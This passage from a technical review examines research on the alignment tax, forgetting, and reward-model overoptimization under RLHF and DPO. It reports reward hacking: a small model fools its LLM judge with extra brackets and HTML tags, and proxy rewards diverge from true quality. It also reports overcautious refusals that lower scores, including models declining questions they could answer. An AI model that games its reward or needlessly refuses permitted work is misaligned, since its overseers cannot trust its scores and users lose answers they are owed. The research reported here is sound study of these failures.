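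Limiting the number of trainable weights reduces forgetting less than choosing the right weights to train. When Yang and colleagues compared LoRA with full training at the same amount learned, the model forgot 20.1% of its MMLU answers with LoRA and 21.4% with full training, but it forgot slightly more of its medical answers with LoRA.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can matter more than any of these choices. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same 678 MMLU questions with two optimisers, gradient descent with momentum and Adam, and tested each resulting model on the same 877 answers the original model knew. With momentum, the model learned 341 of the new answers and forgot 450 of the old ones. With Adam, it learned 647 and forgot 203. Adam may have moved the model less on the old questions, so there could still be a fixed limit on how far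 it can move on them before it forgets. But a developer who saw only the momentum run would have wrongly concluded that the model could not learn half of the new answers without losing half of the old ones.

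## The alignment tax

Developers train chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and this training can cost a model some of its other abilities. The alignment tax is the size of that loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = score before alignment − score after alignment,

where the scores come from tests of general ability. If the result is negative, the model has improved, which some researchers call an alignment bonus.

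The size of the tax depends on the starting point. Sun and colleagues define the tax relative to a pretrained model, but the "before" model in their experiments already follows instructions. Comparing a developer's public base and chat models doesn't isolate the effect of alignment either. As *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out, Meta's differ in instruction tuning, safety filtering and output format as well as RLHF, and Meta does not release the checkpoints in between.

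### Lower scores without lost ability

A model that declines to answer a question gets no credit for being able to answer it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, tested its models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With this prompt, 92.8% of the 6-billion-parameter RLHF model's answers were true, but only 18.7% were both true and informative, compared with 57.4% under an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. The model could therefore answer many of the questions it had declined. Safety training may make a model this cautious even without the prompt.

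A change of style can also lower a score. DROP, a reading test, includes a question about which age group in a city was the second largest, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". The test uses F1, which combines the share of the model's words that match the expected answer with the share of the expected words that the model gives. "That would be ages 25 to 44" scores 0.6 out of 1, because three of its seven words match. A model that becomes wordier can therefore seem to have become worse at reading.

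Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) measures overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has a gap of 0.2. Training can widen this gap without changing any of the model's answers. This harms users who rely on the model's confidence, but it doesn't reduce the model's ability to answer.

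### The first measurements

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) tested a mild form of alignment that needed no training. The researchers gave Anthropic's models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered small models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a language-prediction test, it slightly lowered scores for models of every size, though changing the test's format affected scores much more.

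Context distillation, which trains the prompt's effect into the weights, reduced performance on Lambada by a similarly small amount. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger alignment methods might reduce performance more.

A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues reported larger losses from RLHF. The table shows scores for their 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. The prior is base GPT-3.

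| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU, a translation score) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results of their remedy, a form of replay that combined the RL updates with updates that made pretraining text more likely. This recovered most of the losses without reducing annotators' preference for the answers.

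Increasing the KL penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its default value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the pretrained model as the reference. The reading scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty applies only to the prompts used in RL, which came from OpenAI's customers and cover a much narrower range than pretraining text. A model can evidently stay close to its prior on one set of prompts and still lose ability on another.

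Some of the remaining loss probably came from the format of the answers. Without worked examples, the model trained with pretraining text scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. With examples, the gap shrank to 2 points. A few examples can show a model how short its answers should be, but they can't teach it to read. Format is less likely to explain why plain RLHF hurt performance on SQuADv2 and translation, where scores fell by about 18 and 13 points even with examples.

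### Do larger models pay less?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) found that the tax depended on model size. RLHF severely lowered the scores of Anthropic's smaller models on a wide range of tests. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on prompts without examples and did as well as before on prompts with them. This suggests that RLHF mainly helped the larger models understand what a question was asking for when it came without examples. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models that had already been trained on code.

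InstructGPT's results do not follow this pattern. After plain RLHF, scores on SQuADv2 with examples fell by 10.8 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 10.0 for the 6-billion model and 17.8 for the 175-billion model. The largest model also lost the most on DROP, translation and HellaSwag. Sun and colleagues found no steady trend either when they trained three Qwen2.5 models on safety data with ordinary SFT. Scores for following instructions fell by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. These results show that a large model can still have a large alignment tax. The three studies used different data and methods, so they do not rule out an effect of size when those are held constant.

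OpenAI compared the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of its exam benchmark. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, and concludes that post-training did not substantially alter the model's capability. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions. The quantitative score on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT writing score fell from 90.9% to 84.1%.

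These swings could easily be chance, since each amounts to only three or four answers. The percentages fit a rise from 23 to 27 correct answers out of 40 on the GRE section and a fall from 40 to 37 out of 44 on the SAT section. The average is more informative than any single exam, but gains on some exams can still cancel out losses on others in it.

GPT-4's calibration did get worse. *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes an alternative to RLHF, cites OpenAI's results as evidence that RLHF can significantly harm calibration. But in its own experiments, RLHF slightly improved calibration on MMLU when training started from the base model LLaMA, reducing the error from 0.0212 to 0.0162, and made it worse when training started from an instruction-tuned model.

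### Averaging the weights before and after

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked how the tax builds up during training in OpenLLaMA-3B, which a single before-and-after comparison cannot show. This team is different from the one that studied learning rates. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and used this version as the prior. In each round of alignment, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

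As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. There was therefore no range in which the loss was negligible for all three abilities, which counts against claim 2 as a statement about the whole model.

Lin and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the tax. The best was among the simplest, which was to average the weights of the models before and after RLHF:

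averaged weights = (1 − α) · weights before + α · weights after,

with α between 0 and 1. No further training is needed.

Suppose the alignment tax grows as α² along the line between the two models, while the missing part of the reward gain shrinks as (1 − α)². At the midpoint, the averaged model has a quarter of the tax and three quarters of the reward gain. Real models need not follow these curves, but averaging works well whenever most of the reward gain comes early on the line and most of the damage comes late.

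For a given reward, averaging preserved more ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training with LoRA. With PPO, the RL algorithm that InstructGPT used, averaging also beat a stronger KL penalty. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Even with four tokens of pretraining text for every token of alignment data, replay covered only about 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, so it may have missed some of the abilities tested.

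Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the test scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that both kinds of task rely on similar low-level features, such as good representations of words. They therefore developed a version that divides the network into three blocks and chooses a separate α for each. The table shows its effect on two public 7-billion-parameter chat models. The win rate is how often GPT-4 judged a model's answer better than a reference answer.

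| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score rose, but most only slightly. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores before alignment, so it does not show how much of the tax the averaging recovered. Lin and colleagues recommend an average α of 0.2, which by their formula means keeping four fifths of the original weights. It is surprising that such a mixture would lose none of the alignment, and they may have reversed the labels in their experiments.

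Harmon and colleagues compared models answer by answer and found that averaging a model's weights with those of the checkpoint it started from does not reliably prevent forgetting. They tested three specialised 7-billion-parameter models. Adding even a small share of the original weights made Qwen2.5 Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. OpenThinker, an earlier reasoning model, improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting.

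Harmon and colleagues suggest that their models may have moved too far from their starting points. If two sets of weights are far apart, the straight line between them can pass through models that are worse than either. Harmon and colleagues also note that they merged only two checkpoints, while earlier studies often merged eight or more. Lin and colleagues succeeded with two, however. The kind of training may also matter, because Harmon and colleagues merged models trained heavily on code or reasoning, while Lin and colleagues averaged models after comparatively light preference training.

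### Removing the conflict from each update

Sun and colleagues try to avoid the damage during training instead of repairing it afterwards. As with the method that freezes conflicting weights, they start from the gradients of the old and new losses. But their method, orthogonal gradient projection, keeps every weight trainable and changes the direction of the update. With one old ability to protect, the projected gradient is

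g_projected = g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] · g_old.

In the earlier two-weight example, g_old = (2, −1) and g_new = (−1, −1). The dot product of the two gradients is −1, and the dot product of g_old with itself is 5. The projected gradient is therefore (−1, −1) + 0.2 · (2, −1) = (−0.6, −1.2). Its dot product with g_old is zero, so a small step leaves the old loss almost unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step lowers the new loss by 0.18. The ordinary step lowered it by 0.2 but raised the old loss by 0.1.

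The projection also removes any part of the update that would have improved the old ability. It protects abilities only approximately, because the gradients change with the weights. Sun and colleagues therefore recalculated the old gradients every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. They used two sets of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with up to 200 examples each in the DPO tests.

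Sun and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, using 10,000 safety examples. The table shows the results for Qwen after SFT followed by DPO. StrongReject tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, IFEval tests instruction following, and SimpleQA tests accuracy on short factual questions. The last column averages the six tests they count as general ability.

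| Version | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 | 51.8 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | 64.8 | 0.0 | 42.9 |
| General data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.5 | 54.1 |
| Weights averaged | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 1.6 | 54.5 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 | 55.0 |

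Ordinary training lowered Qwen's general ability by an average of 5.1 points, while projection lowered it by 1.9 points and produced slightly more refusals of harmful requests. For Llama, projection reduced the alignment tax from 6.3 points to 1.4, but it also lowered the StrongReject score from 99.9 to 94.5. Averaging the weights and mixing in general data preserved nearly as much of Qwen's general ability as projection did, but lost much of the effect of the safety training.

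Sun and colleagues report that projection raised Qwen's "average gain", the mean relative change over ten tests, from 33.98% to 42.74%. Four of the tests measure safety. This headline figure is harder to interpret because SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of the improvement. The gain on SimpleQA rose from 0.5 to 3.0 points, a very large change relative to the starting score of 3.3. On MMLU, projection did slightly worse than ordinary training.

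Refusals may also explain part of the tax. The LoRA version had a perfect score for refusing harmful requests but got no factual questions right. It could have been refusing the factual questions too, or it could have lost the ability to answer them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that poorly calibrated refusals can contribute to the tax, but their scores do not distinguish between these two explanations.

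The results are evidence that the training method matters, since the same model and safety data led to very different losses. They are weaker evidence against claim 3, because Sun and colleagues did not measure how far each version had moved from its prior. Both models were instruction-tuned, and reasoning models may behave differently, since in the experiments with Alpaca answers, long reasoning was easier to disrupt than short answers.

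### Is the tax an artefact of model width?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, concludes that the tax is an artefact of ignoring a model's width, the number of values in the vector it uses to represent each token. Across eight Pythia base models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA had a correlation of −0.989, so models better at common-sense reasoning tended to be less truthful. When Amin divided both scores by the model's width, the correlation became +0.963. The sign also flipped in four other model families.

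But dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation by itself. Take four imaginary models whose scores on tests A and B move in exactly opposite directions:

| Relative width | Score A | Score B | A divided by width | B divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 35 | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| 8 | 60 | 30 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

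Dividing the scores by width changes their correlation from −1 to +0.98. Width grows eightfold while score A only doubles and score B falls by a third, so both divided scores fall as the models get wider, regardless of how the two abilities are related. A better test would compare models with the same number of parameters but different widths.

Amin acknowledges this problem and offers other evidence that a narrow output layer is the cause. In Pythia-1B, the similarity between the model's representations of reasoning and truthfulness prompts fell from 0.725 before the output layer to 0.639 after it. A wider output layer raised it to 0.805. But in Pythia-410M, where the tax should also appear, the ordinary output layer increased the similarity. A narrow output layer therefore can't explain the negative correlation across the whole family.

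These base models had no alignment training, so the comparison also doesn't measure the alignment tax. Its scores show how two abilities change with size. Even a sound correction for width would not explain InstructGPT's losses, because GPT-3 had the same width before and after RLHF.

### A necessary cost or a poor recipe?

Most of the measured tax seems to come from particular training recipes. Adding pretraining text to InstructGPT's training removed the drop in performance on SQuADv2, and gradient projection removed more than half of the average drop in both models that Sun and colleagues tested. Annotators liked InstructGPT's answers just as much after the change, and Qwen became no less likely to refuse harmful requests. If alignment unavoidably caused a large loss of ability, these changes should have weakened alignment by about as much as they restored ability.

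That does not prove that the tax can reach zero. Projection still left Qwen 2.9 points lower on MMLU, and it protects only the abilities that its reference data represents. Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.9 with helpfulness data alone and 3.4 with truthfulness data added. Protecting each additional ability rules out another direction for the safety updates. Ruling out two directions barely restricts a model with billions of weights, but nobody knows how many would have to be ruled out to protect everything a general-purpose model can do.

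Some of the loss is intended. For example, a model trained to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent will do worse on a test that asks for those instructions. Bai and colleagues found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in both their reward models and the language models trained with them. Better training can reduce needless refusals, but a developer still has to decide which requests the model should turn down.

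## How far reward training can go before results worsen

Heavy training on a reward can make a model worse in two ways. Its answers may score higher while their quality falls, because the reward no longer matches what the reward's designers want. The model may also forget abilities that the reward never covered. Suppose a developer trains a model to summarise documents, using a reward model that slightly prefers long summaries. The summaries might grow to three pages because length raises the score, and the model might also lose its ability to do algebra.

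Measured quality rises with distance from the starting model, reaches a maximum and then declines. The decline reflects a failure of the reward, known as overoptimization. The peak is therefore better evidence about the reward model than about the language model, even though it resembles the tolerance that claim 2 describes.

### Measuring the peak

Human judges are too expensive to use at every stage of training, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. Its scores defined what counted as a good answer. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score of the language model's answers. The prior was a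 GPT-3 model that they had already fine-tuned on human-written answers.

They optimised in two ways. One was RL without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone but still changes the distribution of answers that a user sees. Its reverse KL from the original model is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

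so choosing the best of 64 answers costs 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.2 nats.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the reverse KL:

- RL: R = d(α − β ln d)
- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

R is zero for the starting model. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. This β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves, and β sets how fast the proxy becomes a less reliable guide to quality.

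The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For RL the slope is α − β ln d − β, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so d* = α/(2β) and the score there is α²/(4β). (One of the paper's captions gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance.)

If α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, d* for RL is e², or about 7.4, and the peak lies at about 55 nats. These values of α and β are illustrative, not measured.

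| Reverse KL (nats) | d | Gold score under RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.75 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.09 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.09 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 1.49 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 0.03 |

This curve is flat near its peak. Any distance from 25 to 100 nats gives at least 94% of the best score, so a developer does not need to stop exactly at the peak. However, the peak's position is very sensitive to the constants. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 55 nats to 181.

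Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The RL formula is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near the starting point, so it is of little use for estimating the effect of the first few nats.

### Why the peak is not a capability limit

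Best-of-n sampling gives the clearest evidence that a score can fall without the model losing ability. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can still do everything it could do before, and the score falls only because the selection among its answers gets worse.

Gao and colleagues give an example in which the prompt is a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The model could still write "A sponge". (From 30,000 answers the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model liked slightly more than the sponge. Single questions do not follow the average curve closely.)

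Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline by themselves. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then optimising the proxy still raises the gold score, on average by half as much as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to become less accurate on the kinds of answers that training moves the model towards. Answer length is a typical cause. If longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, and RL then pushes answers past the length at which this is accurate.

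Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters ("policy" is the RL term for the model under training). The larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. This suggests that the peak doesn't mark a limit of the language model, since such a limit should depend on the model, but two sizes are too few to rule out a trend.

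Changing the reward model had a clearer effect. As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly, while a single value of α fitted all the RL runs. By the formula, a larger reward model moves the peak further out. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped much more than making four passes through the same ones, which did no better than a single pass.

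Gao and colleagues also calculate the effect of training a new reward model partway through, on fresh comparisons of the current model's answers. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, k rounds raise the score at a given d by βd ln k. The peak then moves to k times the original d, or k² times the original KL. In the illustrative case, replacing the reward model once, which gives two rounds, would move the peak from 55 nats to 218. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

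The results count against claim 3 if the peak is treated as a measure of a model's tolerance, since the same language model peaks at different distances under different rewards. They also show a problem with comparing methods by distance. RL moved much further in KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, presumably because it also changes features of the answers that the reward ignores. Moving 55 nats by best-of-n would require choosing from about 10²⁴ answers. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though RL reached a higher peak.

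### How much distance the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a model should move when its developers have M comparisons to learn from. In their theory, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most

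σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the reverse KL.

The best of N draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, and picking it moves the model roughly ln N nats from its prior. This gives the limit that depends on K. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the developers know nothing about the rest. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the data give no further guidance for training.

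The useful distance therefore grows very slowly with the data. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), it is about 9.9 nats with 10,000 comparisons and about 12.2 with 100,000. Ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats and raises the maximum gain by only 11%.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each could achieve. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form can't be determined from that proxy. For the larger proxies, which were trained on noiseless labels, √(ln M) fit better.

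The theory sets a ceiling on improvement but does not explain why quality falls. The proof that the ceiling is nearly reachable uses a proxy equal to the true expected quality given the comparisons. With such a proxy, moving further from the original model stops improving quality but does not reduce it. Aouad and colleagues used their proxies to select or reweight answers that a fixed model had already written, and did not train a language model against them. RL uses KL less efficiently, so their formula cannot tell us at how many nats an RL run should stop.

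### Preference training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, even though these use no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

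As the KL from the starting model grew, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries more often at first, then less often. With a weak constraint, many runs were at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in the square root of the KL, fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

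Model size mattered more here. Under the same constraints, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point and began to deteriorate almost at once. The largest model deteriorated less, and hardly at all with IPO. This seems to contradict the finding that policy size barely matters, but the two can be reconciled because in DPO the language model also acts as the reward model. The implied reward of an answer is proportional to log(π/π₀), the log ratio of its new probability to its old one. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models do help.

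The DPO loss also doesn't fully determine how a model distributes probability among answers. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and one annotator prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. If A and B start out equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. The model can therefore minimize the loss either by splitting all the probability evenly between A and B or by giving nearly all of it to C, which no annotator has seen, and splitting the rest evenly. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues confirmed that DPO, IPO and SLiC can all move substantial probability to answers outside the data.

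### A sweep with abrupt changes

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) reports sudden changes rather than the smooth rise and fall that would give developers some warning before quality collapses. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with DPO at 13 values of β, the weight of the KL penalty, using LoRA for 200 steps per run. The tests were 14 short probes in five categories, including logic and output format. A probe's margin is the log probability the model gives the right answer minus the log probability it gives the wrong one, adjusted for length, so a positive margin means the model favours the right answer.

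The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B.

| β | Logic margin | Format margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.62 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | −0.90 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | −1.09 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | −1.14 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | −1.17 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | −1.24 |

Pollanen describes a narrow band around β = 0.01 in which the logic margin becomes positive, with sharp edges like those of a phase transition. LLaMA's logic margin stayed negative in the corresponding tests, and Qwen's results changed smoothly.

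The evidence for sharp edges is weak. The logic margin ranges from −0.06 to +0.16 between β = 0.008 and 0.020. Five runs at β = 0.006 that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so chance could produce most of that variation. Five runs at β = 0.010 in another experiment averaged +0.29, far from the +0.04 in the table. The results could also reflect a margin that rises and falls gradually with β, plus noise. Each margin is an average over only three logic probes. At β = 0.010 the probes' margins were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, which nearly cancel, so a small change in any of them can flip the sign of the average.

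The format margin fell from +4.44 to −0.62, much more than it varied between seeds at β = 0.006, but this result is based on one run at the smallest β.

Pollanen also tested whether the damage is reversible. Training at β = 0.02 and then at 0.01 left the average logic margin at −0.12, compared with +0.29 after training at 0.01 alone. Pollanen attributes the difference to training at 0.02 first. But the model trained at both values also trained for 400 steps instead of 200, and that alone could have caused the difference. A run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 would distinguish between the two explanations.

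The sweep doesn't show how far the model can move from its starting point before results worsen, because Pollanen did not measure KL divergence. Pollanen treats a larger β as more pressure on the model, whereas in the usual objective a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Without KL measurements, it is unclear which run moved the model furthest.

### What a KL penalty buys

The standard defence against overoptimization is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving so far from its prior that the reward may be wrong. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on gold score as stopping training early. At any given distance from the prior, penalised runs had a higher proxy score than runs without the penalty, but the same gold score. They also stopped moving away from the prior sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training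 settings.

Whether a penalty helps depends on how reliable the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. In some runs, a program checked the answer and its format. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that had access to the correct solution judged the answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models actually solved.

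| Reward and model | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the program as the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made little difference to the larger model's. With the judge as the reward, the penalty prevented a collapse. Without it, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, which would look like catastrophic forgetting on an ordinary benchmark. The smaller model had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. The scores alone do not show whether the larger model had lost the ability to do arithmetic or had only stopped using it.

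The last column shows Ackermann and colleagues' alternative, which penalises the size of the reward's gradient. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights barely alter the reward. They reason that errors in a reward often form narrow spikes. They prove a version of this for continuous actions, but acknowledge that the proof does not carry over directly to text. The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in every row without limiting the distance from the starting model, so preventing overoptimization doesn't require holding a model close to its prior.

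Results can also worsen when the reward comes from checking the answer correctly. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on harder mathematics problems, without a penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group of questions but fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the other four. These losses are small, and all five groups still did better than before training.

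### Moving the reference point

A KL penalty can also hold back useful learning, because it penalizes every change to the model since the start of training. Reference resets get around this by periodically replacing the reference model with a copy of the current one, so the penalty starts again from zero.

In the two-answer example from the first section, the model began with even odds between A and B, and the best trade-off between reward and penalty was 9 to 1. If the current model becomes the new reference, the same calculation multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1. The KL from the new reference is only 0.07 nats, but the KL from the original model has risen from 0.37 to 0.63 nats. A small KL after a reset therefore does not show how far the model has moved in total.

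In theory, k rounds of this kind produce the same model as one round with 1/k of the penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did better in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had a gold reward model compare the summaries with reference summaries. For Pythia 1B, the win rate was 62.2% with a fixed reference model and 78.1% with resets, and no fixed penalty strength they tried matched the resets. Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 0.5B also improved with resets, but Qwen2.5 1.5B did not, going from 82.5% to 82.0%. The researchers attribute the benefit to the later part of each round, when the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the model's current answers. If so, results depend on how the model is trained as well as how far it moves from its starting point.

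The longest of these experiments comes from the chip company NVIDIA. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to reason. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using some 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs. When scores fell or stopped improving, they reset the reference model and the optimiser's internal state.

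When the first run continued without a reset, the model's score on programming contests dropped sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings brought further improvement. By the end, average scores had risen by about 15% in mathematics, 14% in coding and 55% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from correct formatting, because the original model put its answers in a LaTeX box when the instructions called for a different marker.

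In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) had less success with a KL penalty. They trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to write fast programs for graphics processors. It produced correct programs for 82% of test tasks, up from 56%. With longer training, however, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. An early sign was a change in how it began its reasoning. It had always started with "Okay," but after 40 steps it sometimes wrote "Okay Amigos" or something equally odd. Such openings became more common at around step 48, and the nonsense followed about 15 steps later.

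Baronio and colleagues tried KL penalties with weights of 0.001 and 0.01. Both slowed learning without making the model more stable. Limiting the size of each gradient and changing how the loss accounts for answer length worked better, delaying nonsensical output until step 100. Liu and colleagues found a penalty helpful, but theirs had a weight of only 0.0001 and they repeatedly updated the reference model. The tasks and starting models also differed, so the two results need not conflict.

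### Are large distances safe?

The NVIDIA experiment shows that a small model can keep improving on its training tasks for a very long time, which is some evidence against a low fixed limit on useful RL. It is much weaker evidence that the model moved far from its starting point safely, because Liu and colleagues tracked KL only from the current reference and did not report the total KL from the starting model.

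Liu and colleagues also tested their model only on the kinds of task it had trained on. The puzzle test used new examples of the same 96 types of puzzle. They did not report results for translation, general knowledge or ordinary conversation, where forgetting might appear. Baronio and colleagues likewise tested their model only on graphics programs, and Ackermann and colleagues tested each of their models on the task it had trained for.

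The experiments that did test other abilities were shorter. RL on a single task usually caused little forgetting, even without a KL penalty, but RL on five tasks in sequence caused a good deal. Long training on a broad mix of problems could resemble either case. Finding out would require keeping the original model, measuring the trained model's KL from it after every reset, and counting the questions on unrelated tests that the original model answered correctly and the trained model gets wrong.

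## Steering a model's activations too strongly

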